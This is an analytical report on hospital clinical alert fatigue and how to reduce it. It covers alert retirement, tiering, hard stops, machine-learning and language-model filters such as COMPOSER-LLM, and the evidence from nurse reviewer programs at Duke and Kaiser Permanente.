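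Clinicians may pay more attention to the alerts that remain after a hospital cuts some of its pop-ups, although this helps patients only if the hospital keeps the right ones. That is a better reason to cut them than saving time, which is a fairly weak one. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system where interruptive alerts fired 53,106 times a month on inpatient wards and took about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or roughly five seconds each. Removing half of them would save about 35 hours a month across the whole system.

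### Retiring alerts

A few alerts can cause much of the burden. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* examined 1,500 interruptive alerts at one institution in the first half of 2023 and found that 11 of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of the 11 had a stable pattern, but the other three became much more frequent during the study, which can be a sign that a rule has broken.

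In 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville ran two three-month rounds of Clickbusters, a program that recruited hospital staff to look for bad alerts. Twenty-four volunteers chose alerts from a ranked list, read the rule behind each one, looked at cases in which clinicians had dismissed it, checked the medical evidence and proposed a change (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, 2022). The program's sponsors or a clinical governance committee then decided on each proposal (VUMC News, *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts*, 2022).

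The volunteers reviewed 84 of the hospital's 419 alerts. They turned off 10, modified 42 and left 32 unchanged. The program cut the number of times alerts fired each week by 71,227, from 488,425. McCoy and colleagues give the reduction as 15.43%, but they seem to have added together percentages from two rounds with different starting points. The reduction was 14.6% of the original total.

More than half of that reduction came from a single unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness, which a primary care doctor had identified. All the other changes cut the total by about 6%. McCoy and colleagues describe every prevented firing as a click saved, although only 9% of the original firings interrupted anyone. They did not measure whether any patient missed care because of the changes.

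In 2022, Gunma University Hospital in Japan removed two types of alert. One warned that a drug was "powerful", and the other appeared when a prescription contained seven or more drugs, a prescription the hospital would be paid less for. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) estimate that the change spared doctors about 13,000 interruptions a month. They also compared prescribing in the 12 months before the change with the 12 months after. The share of prescriptions for powerful drugs began to fall, while the share with seven or more drugs rose by half a percentage point (p = 0.0096).

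Takizawa and colleagues' figures show a small but significant rise in prescribing, although the researchers conclude that it did not change significantly. The government had introduced the payment rule to discourage doctors from prescribing too many drugs, so the second alert may have been doing some good. The researchers saw no harm to patients, but they don't describe a systematic search for it.

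Hospitals often add alerts more easily than they remove them. "Too many alerts, hard to take out after we put in," one participant says in *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems*. None of the hospital staff in that study had evidence for their opinions about whether their alerts worked. Without such evidence, nobody can show that an alert is useless. Hospitals also fear being sued over an alert they have switched off, according to Masud and colleagues. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, recommends that managers track both overrides and patient safety after a change. The safety data would give review committees a reason to restore an alert they shouldn't have removed.

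### When the patient has already taken the drug

Many alerts are useful for only some patients, so a hospital may prefer to suppress them selectively. Repeated alerts for the same patient are an obvious target, since clinicians in New York accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats.

Hospitals could make drug allergy alerts more selective by checking which drugs a patient has already tolerated. For example, if a patient with a recorded morphine allergy has since taken codeine in the hospital without trouble, the system could stop warning clinicians about codeine.

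At the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital, clinicians overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 allergy alerts that fired for 9,111 patients in 2023. Masud and colleagues found that in 70% of cases the patient had received the same drug before, and in 52% the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. The researchers suggest that the hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts.

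The lower figure is much easier to defend. If the only earlier dose came before anyone recorded the allergy, that dose may have caused the reaction. Even a later dose shows only that the patient received the drug. Masud and colleagues assumed the patient had tolerated it, without checking the charts for reactions. They also warn that some drugs, such as vancomycin, can cause a reaction in someone who tolerated them before.

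Their counts also show what the hospital might lose.

| | Alerts | Accepted by the clinician | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient had received the drug before | 71,357 | 718 | 1.0% |
| No record of an earlier dose | 30,135 | 356 | 1.2% |

Suppressing every alert in the first row would remove 70% of the alerts, but also two-thirds of those that clinicians heeded. Some of the 718 acceptances may have been mistakes, in which a doctor withheld a drug the patient could safely take, and others may have prevented a reaction. The study can't distinguish between them because the researchers analyzed old records and did not suppress any alerts.

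A hospital could start by suppressing allergy alerts for patients who have had the drug before, but only for drugs where an earlier dose is good evidence of safety. It could also keep the alert but show the earlier doses in it, or display it without interrupting the clinician, as Masud and colleagues suggest. But they say common commercial EHRs let hospitals filter allergy alerts only by the type and severity of the recorded reaction, so a hospital may need its vendor's help.

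### Letting only the gravest alerts interrupt

Hospitals can also rank alerts by severity, which is often called tiering. Alerts about the most dangerous drug combinations interrupt the doctor, while those about less dangerous ones appear without interrupting or not at all.

Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) describes a trial of this approach in nine Dutch intensive care units. The trial included 9,887 patients and, like SCREEN, introduced the change in random order. The new software warned doctors only about drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. Patients received 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations with the new alerts, compared with 35.6 without them. After adjustment, the reduction was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Doctors also monitored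 patients better when they couldn't avoid a risky combination, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

This is unusually good evidence because the researchers randomized the change and measured what patients received. But only five of the nine units had interaction alerts beforehand. The trial introduced them in the other four, so the 12% doesn't come purely from cutting useless alerts. The main outcome also counted only high-risk combinations, so it can't show whether patients were harmed by milder interactions that the software no longer flagged.

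Smaller studies support tiering less clearly. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020) cites one in which switching off irrelevant interaction alerts and adjusting others by severity cut overrides from 33.6 to 4.6 per 100 orders. That figure would have fallen even if the hospital had removed useful alerts, because clinicians can't override an alert they don't see. In another study the paper cites, acceptance rose by 50% after alerts were ranked by severity, even though the number of alerts increased by 60%, which fits the cry wolf explanation.

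The severity of the possible harm isn't enough to identify a useful alert. In the Alabama data, potentially life-threatening reactions accounted for about 13% of the overridden alerts with a recorded reaction, so interrupting clinicians only for those reactions would eliminate most of the pop-ups. But clinicians also overrode 98.5% of the alerts for life-threatening reactions, perhaps because the patient had reacted to a different drug in the same broad group.

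Moving an alert to passive display keeps the information available. In Clickbusters, one participant replaced a pop-up about high blood pressure in children with a marker beside the blood pressure reading. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, found positive results in every study of passive alerts it included, but none of those studies was randomized. Only interruptive alerts had support from randomized trials. A hospital that makes this change should check whether clinicians still act on the alert.

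### Thresholds and silent periods

For alerts based on a measurement or a score, hospitals can raise the threshold or require the abnormal value to last for some time. *Alert burden when monitoring patients’ vital signs continuously at home*, a 2026 study, applied both kinds of filter to data from discharged patients. The median fell from 74 to 5 alerts per patient per day, but the study could not show whether the remaining alerts would still have caught the patients who were getting worse.

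When many alarms are brief, as when a sensor slips, hospitals can avoid some of them by waiting for an abnormal value to persist before alerting staff. This also delays every true warning by the length of the wait. A delay of a few minutes would hardly matter for sepsis but could matter a great deal for a patient who has stopped breathing.

In simulations with version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, silencing greatly reduced the number of alerts but could hide a later, better-timed one, so the length of the silence matters. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, a 2026 study of children in intensive care, compared simulated silences of 0, 12 and 24 hours, but 12 hours is a long time for these patients.

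The COMPOSER sepsis alert in San Diego went quiet only after a nurse had responded to it. If alerts instead go quiet as soon as one fires, a busy nurse who misses it may not get another for hours. A hospital could also let a new alert through if the patient's score rises sharply during the quiet period, since the rise would be new information.

### Hard stops

Hospitals can also make an important alert very difficult to override. A randomized trial at two academic medical centers in Philadelphia tested this in 2006 and 2007 for orders that combined warfarin, a blood thinner, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can make warfarin dangerously strong. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians either to a nearly hard stop on these orders or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened.

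The hard stop changed far more orders. Clinicians dropped the second drug for at least ten minutes after 57.2% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of 148 in the other group. But four patients in the hard stop group had to wait for a drug they needed immediately, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The university's review board ended the trial after six months, according to Penn Medicine.

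If the hard stop group had responded at the usual rate, clinicians would have abandoned about 26 orders instead of 111. The hard stop therefore led them to abandon about 85 more orders, or 21 for each known delay. That could be worthwhile if many of those patients would otherwise have bled, but the trial's main measure was whether the doctor reordered the drug, so an abandoned order counted as a success even when the patient urgently needed the drug.

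A hard stop is safest when the order is almost never right. Some patients need warfarin and this antibiotic together, with close monitoring, so a hospital that blocks the combination must give doctors a fast way to get an exception, including at night.

### Filters that predict what clinicians will ignore

Reviewing alerts by hand is slow, but machine learning can do some of the sorting. One kind of filter predicts whether a clinician will respond to an alert and hides the alert if a response is unlikely.

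Chen and colleagues built such a filter for a shingles vaccine reminder at NYU Langone Health in New York. The reminder appeared passively in a side tab, and clinicians ordered the vaccine only about 5% of the time. The model used information about the patient and clinician, including how often that clinician had responded before. Clinicians' response rates ranged from 0% to 92%. Each day, the software scored the next day's appointments and hid the reminder for those that scored below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to remove about half of the reminders, but the software never hid the reminder at a patient's first primary care visit.

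The researchers turned the filter on and off in alternate weeks for six weeks. Weekly reminders fell from 6,124 to 3,541, while vaccine orders hardly changed, at 331 a week without the filter and 326 with it (p = 0.38). The order data are better evidence than a count of alerts because they would have shown a large drop in vaccinations. But with only three weeks with the filter and three without, the pilot could have missed a small drop.

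The stable orders may also be less reassuring than they look. The filter works partly by hiding the reminder from clinicians who always ignore it, and they are the ones who most need to change. Hiding it won't reduce their vaccine orders, but their patients still need the vaccine, and nothing now prompts these clinicians to offer it.

The same problem is more serious for drug warnings. A filter trained on past overrides counts every overridden alert as useless, even though some overrides were mistakes. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reviewed medical records and found that only 7.3% of medication alerts were appropriate. Physicians responded inappropriately to 6% of all alerts, and almost twice as many of those responses were to appropriate alerts as to inappropriate ones.

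In 1,000 alerts, that would mean 73 appropriate ones, of which physicians mishandled about 39. A filter trained on their responses could learn to hide those 39 along with the hundreds of useless ones, and it would look very accurate when judged against the same responses. A review by Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024), *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, includes a model that could remove 54% of alerts while keeping at least 99% of those that users had accepted. The 99% figure doesn't account for any appropriate alerts that users had wrongly overridden.

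When a filter wrongly hides an important alert, the mistake is hard to detect because nobody can respond to an alert they never see. A hospital could keep showing a small random sample of the alerts the filter would hide and ask experts to review what happened to those patients. It would be better to train the filter on experts' judgments of which alerts were appropriate, though this would take far more work than collecting clicks.

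Vanderbilt tried having a model suggest changes to alert rules while people decided whether to make them. For example, the model might find that clinicians are less likely to accept a breast cancer screening alert for a patient in hospice care. According to VUMC News' *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024), researchers found 96 of 1,727 suggestions useful. Of these, 76 matched changes that staff later made by hand, and interviews with clinicians supported the other 20. Together, the 96 changes would have eliminated 9.3% of nearly 3 million alerts. A committee would have to read about 18 suggestions for each useful one, but it could reject any that would hide important warnings.

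### Fewer alerts, but also fewer corrections

Other models look for prescribing errors directly. Graafsma and colleagues found only ten studies of AI for improving hospital medication alerts, and two of the systems were in use. None of the studies tested its model at an outside hospital. The studies that reported alert burden found that it fell by 14% to 90%.

MedAware, a commercial system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, has the most striking results. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* credits it with almost 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rule-based system and over eight times as many prescribing changes, though the second figure is the rate of changes per alert. The table converts the percentages in Graafsma and colleagues' review into numbers per 1,000 prescriptions.

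| Per 1,000 prescriptions | Rule-based system | MedAware |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 371 | 4 |
| Clinically relevant alerts | 59 | 3.4 |
| Alerts that changed practice | 20 | 1.7 |

MedAware's alerts were much more likely to be worth reading, but the older system's alerts led to more than ten times as many changes. Replacing the older system with MedAware could have lost the hospital most of its relevant alerts. The hospital ran both, and 60% of MedAware's alerts came from monitoring patients after the prescription, which the older system didn't do. MedAware therefore looks more useful as an addition than as a way to reduce the total number of alerts.

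### Language models that check the notes

Sepsis models mostly use numbers and codes, but a doctor's notes may explain an abnormal result. For example, a fast pulse and low blood pressure could come from sepsis or from the bleeding ulcer that the doctor has just described. The developers of the COMPOSER sepsis model therefore added a language model that reads the notes, as Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*.

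COMPOSER already withheld doubtful alerts by not scoring patients who were too unlike those in its training data. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* reports that COMPOSER produced 78% fewer false alarms per hour than a simpler neural network in another hospital's emergency department. The simpler network's PPV was 13%. If COMPOSER had kept all the true alarms, its PPV should have been about 40%, but it was only 13.4%. Either COMPOSER also lost many true alarms, or alarms were counted differently for the two measures.

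The new version, COMPOSER-LLM, calculates a risk score from 0 to 1 every hour. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert immediately. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model searches the notes for signs such as fever, chest pain or a positive flu test. A separate calculation uses those signs to rank severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it. In this range, the nurse gets an alert only if sepsis is among the top five and the language model also finds a suspicion of bacterial infection. After an alert, the system sends no more for six hours.

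Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER with a language model added in two emergency departments in May and June 2024, with the alerts hidden from staff. Among 754 patient visits, PPV was 58.2%, compared with 25.1% for COMPOSER alone, and both versions caught 70.8% of the sepsis cases. The researchers reported that false alarms fell from about 16 to 4 a day in a 20-bed unit. Simply asking the language model whether the patient had sepsis worked much worse, catching only 34.4% of cases in an earlier set of patients.

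These figures are probably too favorable, because the researchers counted correct alerts more readily than false ones. For a patient with sepsis, an alert counted as correct if sepsis ranked in the top five. For a patient without sepsis, it counted as false only if sepsis ranked first, so a nurse could get a false alert with sepsis ranked third that didn't count against the system. The study also left out patients whose scores never exceeded 0.5, so any sepsis cases among them didn't count as missed.

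Two doctors on the research team reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Shashikumar and colleagues argue that most of these patients would have benefited from the alert. Some may have, but their infections were only suspected, and for borderline scores the software had selected patients whose notes suggested an infection.

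That selection could also make the system less useful as an early warning. When the notes suggest a bacterial infection, the doctor who wrote them may already be considering sepsis. But if the doctor has missed the infection, the notes may not mention it, and the filter could hide the alert for a patient who badly needs one. The hidden trial could not measure how often this would happen or whether nurses and doctors would have treated anyone sooner.

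## Does it help to put a dedicated reviewer between the model and the bedside?

A hospital can pay a nurse to read a patient's notes before an alert goes out, instead of having software do it. This can spare the treating team some interruptions, and it probably helps patients if the nurse can send someone to the bedside. The best evidence comes from Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, where fewer patients died after an alert once remote nurses began screening the alerts. But the same program also put rapid response nurses on duty around the clock, so Kaiser's study can't show how much the screening contributed.

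### Duke's Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina first tried a pop-up. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that the alert appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients and that staff canceled 86% of the notifications. For its next system, Sepsis Watch, Duke sent the score to the hospital's rapid response nurses instead of displaying it to the treating doctors. These nurses had critical care experience and already handled emergencies on the wards.

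*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes Sepsis Watch, which went live in the emergency department in November 2018. A neural network calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every hour, and a separate program checked every five minutes whether the patient already met the criteria for sepsis. The nurse on duty carried a tablet that showed each patient as a colored card. Black meant the patient met the criteria, and red meant a risk score above 60%. At that threshold, the model's positive predictive value was 20%.

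For each black or red card, the nurse opened the patient's record and looked at the reason for the visit, medical history, vital signs, laboratory results and medications. One nurse relied most on the emergency staff's notes, which the model did not use. After reviewing the record, the nurse phoned the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, who decided whether to treat for sepsis. The nurse was not allowed to diagnose or treat.

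If the doctor decided to treat, the nurse moved the card to a treatment list and wrote a standard note in the patient's record. The nurse then tracked the SEP-1 steps due within three and six hours, and phoned the bedside nurse if, for example, nobody had given the antibiotics the doctor had ordered. If the doctor decided against treatment, the card went to a list of screened patients. An early version of the app let nurses hide a patient for 12 hours, but the developers removed this option so that every patient stayed visible.

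Duke set the threshold so that one nurse would get no more than about four high-risk alerts an hour. On an average day, about 14 patients met the sepsis criteria and about 7 were at high risk, so roughly two-thirds of the nurse's cases already met the criteria. Following up on these patients was a large part of the plan. Duke's clinicians thought most failures in sepsis care came from missed treatment steps, and before the launch only 51% of the emergency department's sepsis patients got antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours.

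At first, the nurse had to phone the doctor about every black or red card, even if the chart showed that the doctor was already treating sepsis. Doctors got a phone call instead of a pop-up, but the nurse didn't filter out any alerts. Duke later dropped the call for patients whose doctors had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

### What doctors and nurses thought of the calls

That change followed interviews with eight rapid response nurses and seven emergency physicians in the first six months (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020, *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*). The physicians said they were more likely to ignore pop-ups than phone calls, which got their attention immediately. But they also resented being interrupted. One described the calls as "completely disruptive to workflow", and even less helpful when they contained nothing new.

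Another physician said that every order for blood cultures led to a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model had much the same problem, because it too used doctors' actions as inputs. A reviewer can see from the chart that the doctor is already considering an infection, but must still interrupt the doctor if the rules require a call.

A reviewer also can't do much about the patients a model misses. One physician had at least two patients go to intensive care without ever getting a call about them. The nurses could see every emergency patient on the tablet, but their instructions were to review the black and red cards.

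To make the calls more welcome, the nurses grouped several patients into one call, avoided shift changes, and mentioned a detail from the chart to show that they had read it. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call this "repair" work because the nurses had to mend working relationships that the new system had disrupted. They argue that such work is often hidden and undervalued. Royer (2020), summarizing *Repairing Innovation*, explains that the calls reversed the usual hierarchy, with nurses phoning senior doctors about patients the nurses had never seen.

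Doctors sometimes asked why the model had flagged a patient, and the nurses couldn't tell them. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. Duke had given explanations low priority because sepsis has many causes and the treatment is largely the same for all of them. That reasoning makes sense for choosing a treatment, but it doesn't help a nurse persuade a doctor who thinks the patient looks fine.

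### Did Sepsis Watch help patients?

Duke University planned to compare treatment and deaths before and after the launch. The registry entry, *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, lists 32,003 participants and a completion date of July 2019, but Duke doesn't appear to have published the main results.

HIMSS, a health technology organization, credits the program with a 31% fall in sepsis mortality, but it gives no method and presents the result as a success for its own hospital rating scheme. Its figures for Duke's earlier alerts are also hard to reconcile. It reports about 5.5 false alerts for each correct one, but also says that only 6.8% of flagged patients had sepsis, which would mean nearly 14 false flags for each correct one. The two figures may count different things, but HIMSS doesn't explain the difference.

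Even if fewer patients died, the model may not be the reason. Royer reports that Elish and Watkins wondered whether the nurses' calls had helped simply by keeping sepsis on doctors' minds. One physician interviewed by Sandhu and colleagues described thinking about sepsis more while waiting for the phone to ring. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that the model worked well in another health system's emergency departments, with AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.960. But the study tested only the model's predictions, without the nurses.

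### Kaiser's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor predicts deterioration in general, not just sepsis. Every hour, it estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within the next 12 hours, and it issues an alert when that risk reaches 8%. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that this threshold produced about one new alert a day for every 35 patients, with a sensitivity of 49%.

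*What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) describes how Kaiser extended its program from two pilot hospitals to 19 more. During the pilot, clinicians could see the scores on their own screens. Kaiser removed the scores when it expanded the program and sent the alerts to a team of remote nurses instead. A remote nurse reads the patient's chart and contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital, and the two review the case together. The rapid response nurse assesses the patient and consults the doctor, who may start treatment, move the patient to intensive care or ask for a palliative care consultation. The remote nurse then checks the chart to make sure the hospital has followed up.

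The rapid response nurse has three hours to do this and record it in a standard form, according to AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023). Compliance has consistently been above 90%.

Paulson and colleagues put the total at about 16,000 alerts a year across 21 hospitals. That is about two a day for each hospital and fewer than two an hour for the whole remote team, so the nurses should have time to read each chart properly.

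Escobar and colleagues compared patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals using the program with similar patients at hospitals that had not yet started, including patients from the year before the rollout. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of the 15,487 patients in the program had died, compared with 20.4% of the 28,462 comparison patients (counting each hospital stay as one patient). The table shows the adjusted ratios and includes patients who never reached the threshold.

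| Outcome within 30 days | Patients who reached the threshold (95% confidence interval) | Patients who did not (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90) | 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02) |
| Admission to intensive care | 0.91 (0.84 to 0.98) | 0.94 (0.89 to 0.99) |
| Alive, out of the hospital and not readmitted | 1.04 (1.02 to 1.06) | 1.00 (0.99 to 1.00) |

Escobar and colleagues estimate that the program prevented 520 deaths a year. But multiplying their rate of 3.0 deaths prevented per 1,000 eligible patients by the 153,000 hospital stays a year they cite gives about 460.

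The study was large, but it wasn't randomized. Kaiser started with the three hospitals where it expected the most deaths and other bad outcomes, and chose the order of the other 16 for practical reasons. Escobar and colleagues adjusted for trends over time, differences between hospitals and how ill the patients were. But they found no clinically significant change in treatments or in how staff measured vital signs, so it isn't clear how the program would have saved lives. They concede that a broader change in the hospitals' culture could be responsible.

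The second column of the table is some evidence against that explanation. A general improvement in care should also have helped patients who never reached the threshold, but their mortality hardly changed. However, these patients were already much less likely to die, so better emergency care might not have made much difference to them.

The results from the last hospitals to join are suspiciously good. At the first hospital, raw mortality after an alert fell from 20% to 15%. At the last six, which started between mid-November 2018 and January 2019, it fell from about 20% to 11%, even though their staff had used the program for less than four months when the study ended.

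One reason may be that Escobar and colleagues counted missing outcomes as favorable. Follow-up seems to have stopped when the study did, so some patients who died after that date may have counted as survivors. Because every hospital was using the program by then, this error could only make the program look better. It would affect about 1,000 of the 15,487 hospital stays, too few to explain most of the difference in mortality. The program probably reduced deaths, though perhaps by less than 16%.

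### Sending a team without a screener

Hospitals can also skip the preliminary review and send staff straight to the patient. At two emergency departments in a large pediatric health system, an interruptive alert notified the nurse when a child's sepsis score crossed the threshold, and staff then called a huddle to decide what to do. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compared 741 children with sepsis before the change with 1,114 afterward.

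Children got their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner (p = 0.03) and their first antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner (p = 0.05). The 30-day death rate fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), but the difference was not statistically significant. The share of visits with sepsis also rose, from 0.28% to 0.34%. If staff had started to recognize milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even without better treatment.

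Unlike a remote nurse, the people in a huddle can examine the child. But each false alarm takes several of them away from other patients, and only about one visit in 300 involved sepsis. A hospital with many false alarms might do better to have one person check the chart before calling the others.

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, went further and automatically called the rapid response team when a patient's deterioration score was high. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes an evaluation by Nahass and colleagues, who found fewer deaths in the hospital and more calls to the team. This association doesn't establish that the automatic calls reduced deaths.

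AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a 2024 news item from a nursing leadership organization, credits the deterioration score and a sepsis alert with a 20% fall in deaths over two years. The health system had also begun reviewing patient deaths for lessons, and deaths from COVID-19 were falling across the country.

An older British system also sent abnormal vital signs straight to a rapid response team. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017) report in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* that notifications in two ward areas of a general hospital rose from 405 to 524, while deaths fell from 173 to 147. Mortality fell from 8.1% to 6.5%, as there were slightly more patients in the later period. However, this was a before-and-after comparison at a single hospital.

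The randomized evidence is less encouraging. In a trial by Kollef and colleagues, cited by Escobar and colleagues, a rapid response team received automated deterioration alerts. Patients had shorter stays but were no less likely to die in the hospital or need intensive care. The trial was much smaller than the Kaiser study, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

Calling the team automatically saves the time a screener would take, and nobody can wrongly dismiss an alert before the team arrives. But the team then has to handle all the false alarms. If there are too many, its members may start to respond more slowly, as doctors do with pop-ups.

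### What made the review more than a click

Of the reasons a dedicated reviewer might help, having more time has the most support. Clinicians at both UCLA and Johns Hopkins responded less well to alerts when they had recently received many. Kaiser's rapid response nurses have no regular patients, and its model predicts 12 hours ahead, so they can spend an hour on a case and still intervene in time. Duke's nurses had to fit their reviews around emergencies elsewhere in the hospital. Neither Kaiser nor Duke tested whether reviewers with more time made better decisions.

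Reviewers plausibly improve on a model by using information it lacks, such as the doctor's notes or the patient's appearance. Adding a language model that read the notes raised COMPOSER's PPV in a hidden trial. But Duke and Kaiser did not report how often their nurses correctly rejected false alerts or wrongly rejected true ones, which would test this directly. Chart review also has limits. One Duke nurse said, "I'm looking at a computer screen. I don't actually see the patients themselves." At Kaiser, a second nurse assesses the patient in person.

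A reviewer's **authority** matters both for dismissing alerts and for pressing doctors to act on them. Duke's original rules didn't let nurses dismiss alerts they could see were redundant. Nurses also had little power to press a doctor who disagreed. One said it would be hard to insist on antibiotics because the emergency physicians didn't know the rapid response nurses, and another said they wouldn't argue. Kaiser's remote nurses can decide whether an alert needs a response, and the three-hour deadline gives them a reason to follow up if nobody acts. This evidence comes from interviews and compliance figures, which can't show whether more authority led to better care.

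Requiring a **recorded reason** might help, but this too is unproven. Clinicians at the Saudi hospitals typed "CCCC" to get past a pop-up, so a required entry doesn't guarantee that anyone thought about the alert. At Kaiser, the remote nurse reads the chart afterward and is more likely to notice a meaningless entry. Duke's standard note covered only patients whose doctors had agreed to treat sepsis. For the others, nurses could add a short comment in the app, limited at first to 80 characters. A fuller record of the dismissals would have been more useful for finding mistakes.

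Some evidence from Duke suggests that **feedback** helps. The nurses received weekly reports and generally believed that Sepsis Watch was improving care. The emergency physicians were more doubtful, and several asked to hear about cases that they had missed and the model had caught. But the nurses also had a much bigger part in designing the system and used it every day, so feedback may explain little of the difference in their views.

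Duke's weekly reports also left out the most useful number: how many patients developed sepsis after a doctor had dismissed the warning. Without it, nurses and doctors can't find out whether they dismiss alerts too quickly. The reports covered eight other measures, such as how many patients appeared on the tablet and how many got antibiotics on time. Duke did appoint an external safety board, and the clinicians set targets and discussed switching Sepsis Watch off if it missed them.

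### Cost, delay and tedium

A dedicated reviewer is expensive. AHRQ reports that Kaiser needed 4.2 full-time rapid response nurses per hospital. At 40 hours a week each, they cover the 168 hours in a week, which is just enough to keep one nurse on duty at all times, with no allowance for vacations or sickness. The remote nurses cost extra.

Staffing the 19 hospitals in the study with 4.2 nurses each takes about 80 positions. If the program prevented even a tenth of the estimated 460 deaths a year, it would prevent one death a year for roughly every two positions, which many hospitals would consider good value. But Kaiser can spread the cost of its remote team over 21 hospitals, and Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that many hospitals may be unable to do the same.

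Duke used nurses it already employed, but setting up the program took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or about four years of full-time work for one person. That total excludes the time of students and trainees who helped. It includes building the model, so a hospital that bought one would need fewer hours.

Reviewers also add delay. Some Duke nurses waited for more test results before they felt confident enough to call, even though the model was meant to give an early warning. One described waiting an hour or two to reach a doctor who was busy with an emergency. A delay that long could cancel out the benefit of the alert, because patients in Duke's emergency department typically met the sepsis criteria about two hours after arrival, and guidelines recommend antibiotics within an hour for those in shock. Kaiser's 12-hour warnings leave more time for review.

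A reviewer could also develop alert fatigue. At a PPV of 20%, four out of five red cards are false alarms, and someone who reads these charts all day might start to skim them. Duke's nurses handled only about ten patients per 12-hour shift, alongside other work, and some enjoyed the change. One preferred the role to physical work on the unit because it "allows me to step back and use my mind in a different way". Another thought the hospital should recruit only people who wanted the job. These interviews took place while the role was still new, so they provide little evidence of how nurses would feel about it after two years.

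### When nurses think the protocol is wrong

A reviewer who is supposed to get every treatment step completed may push for treatment that a patient shouldn't have. The AI Incident Database's *Nurses* page lists a 2026 report from a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. A nurse said that a sepsis alert nearly led to a dialysis patient getting potentially inappropriate intravenous fluids, but a clinician intervened. Large amounts of fluid can be dangerous for such patients because their kidneys can't remove the excess. This single account doesn't show how often nurses face such pressure.

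Some doctors at Duke felt a different kind of pressure, because they worried that they would be sued for malpractice if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis. Early on, some asked the nurses whether the calls were connected to a lawsuit. A doctor with that worry might give antibiotics mainly for self-protection. Duke's planned evaluation included measures of overtreatment, which would help show whether this happened.

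The evidence for the treatment steps is also weaker than their prominence in these programs suggests. Duke chose compliance with them as its trial's main outcome. *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford et al., 2025) reviewed 17 observational studies of Medicare's SEP-1 measure and found no moderate- or high-quality evidence that complying with it or introducing it was linked to lower mortality. Prompt antibiotics may still save patients with sepsis. But a hospital could raise its compliance by having nurses follow up on every step and see no change in deaths, and a nurse who objects to a step for a particular patient may well be right.

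A hospital can reduce this risk by letting the reviewer record that a step is unsuitable, and by not counting that as a failure. The person at the bedside also needs an easy way to stop the protocol, since a remote nurse may miss something obvious in the room.

### Have these roles lasted?

Kaiser's remote nurses began work during the rollout that started in 2016, and a flyer from Kaiser Permanente (2024) still described an off-site team of nurses who review each alert. Duke extended Sepsis Watch to the emergency departments of its two community hospitals in June 2019, and Malone (2020), in *Duke’s Augmented Intelligence System Helps Prevent Sepsis in the ED*, confirms that all three hospitals were using it. It is less clear whether rapid response nurses there still make the calls.

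Other hospitals have created similar jobs. At Tampa General Hospital in Florida, rapid response nurses run the sepsis program around the clock and evaluate at-risk patients themselves, according to Healthcare IT News' *Tampa General tech decreases sepsis early death rate from 6% to 4%*. The hospital itself supplied the death rates in that headline, and the drop could partly reflect staff identifying more mild cases.

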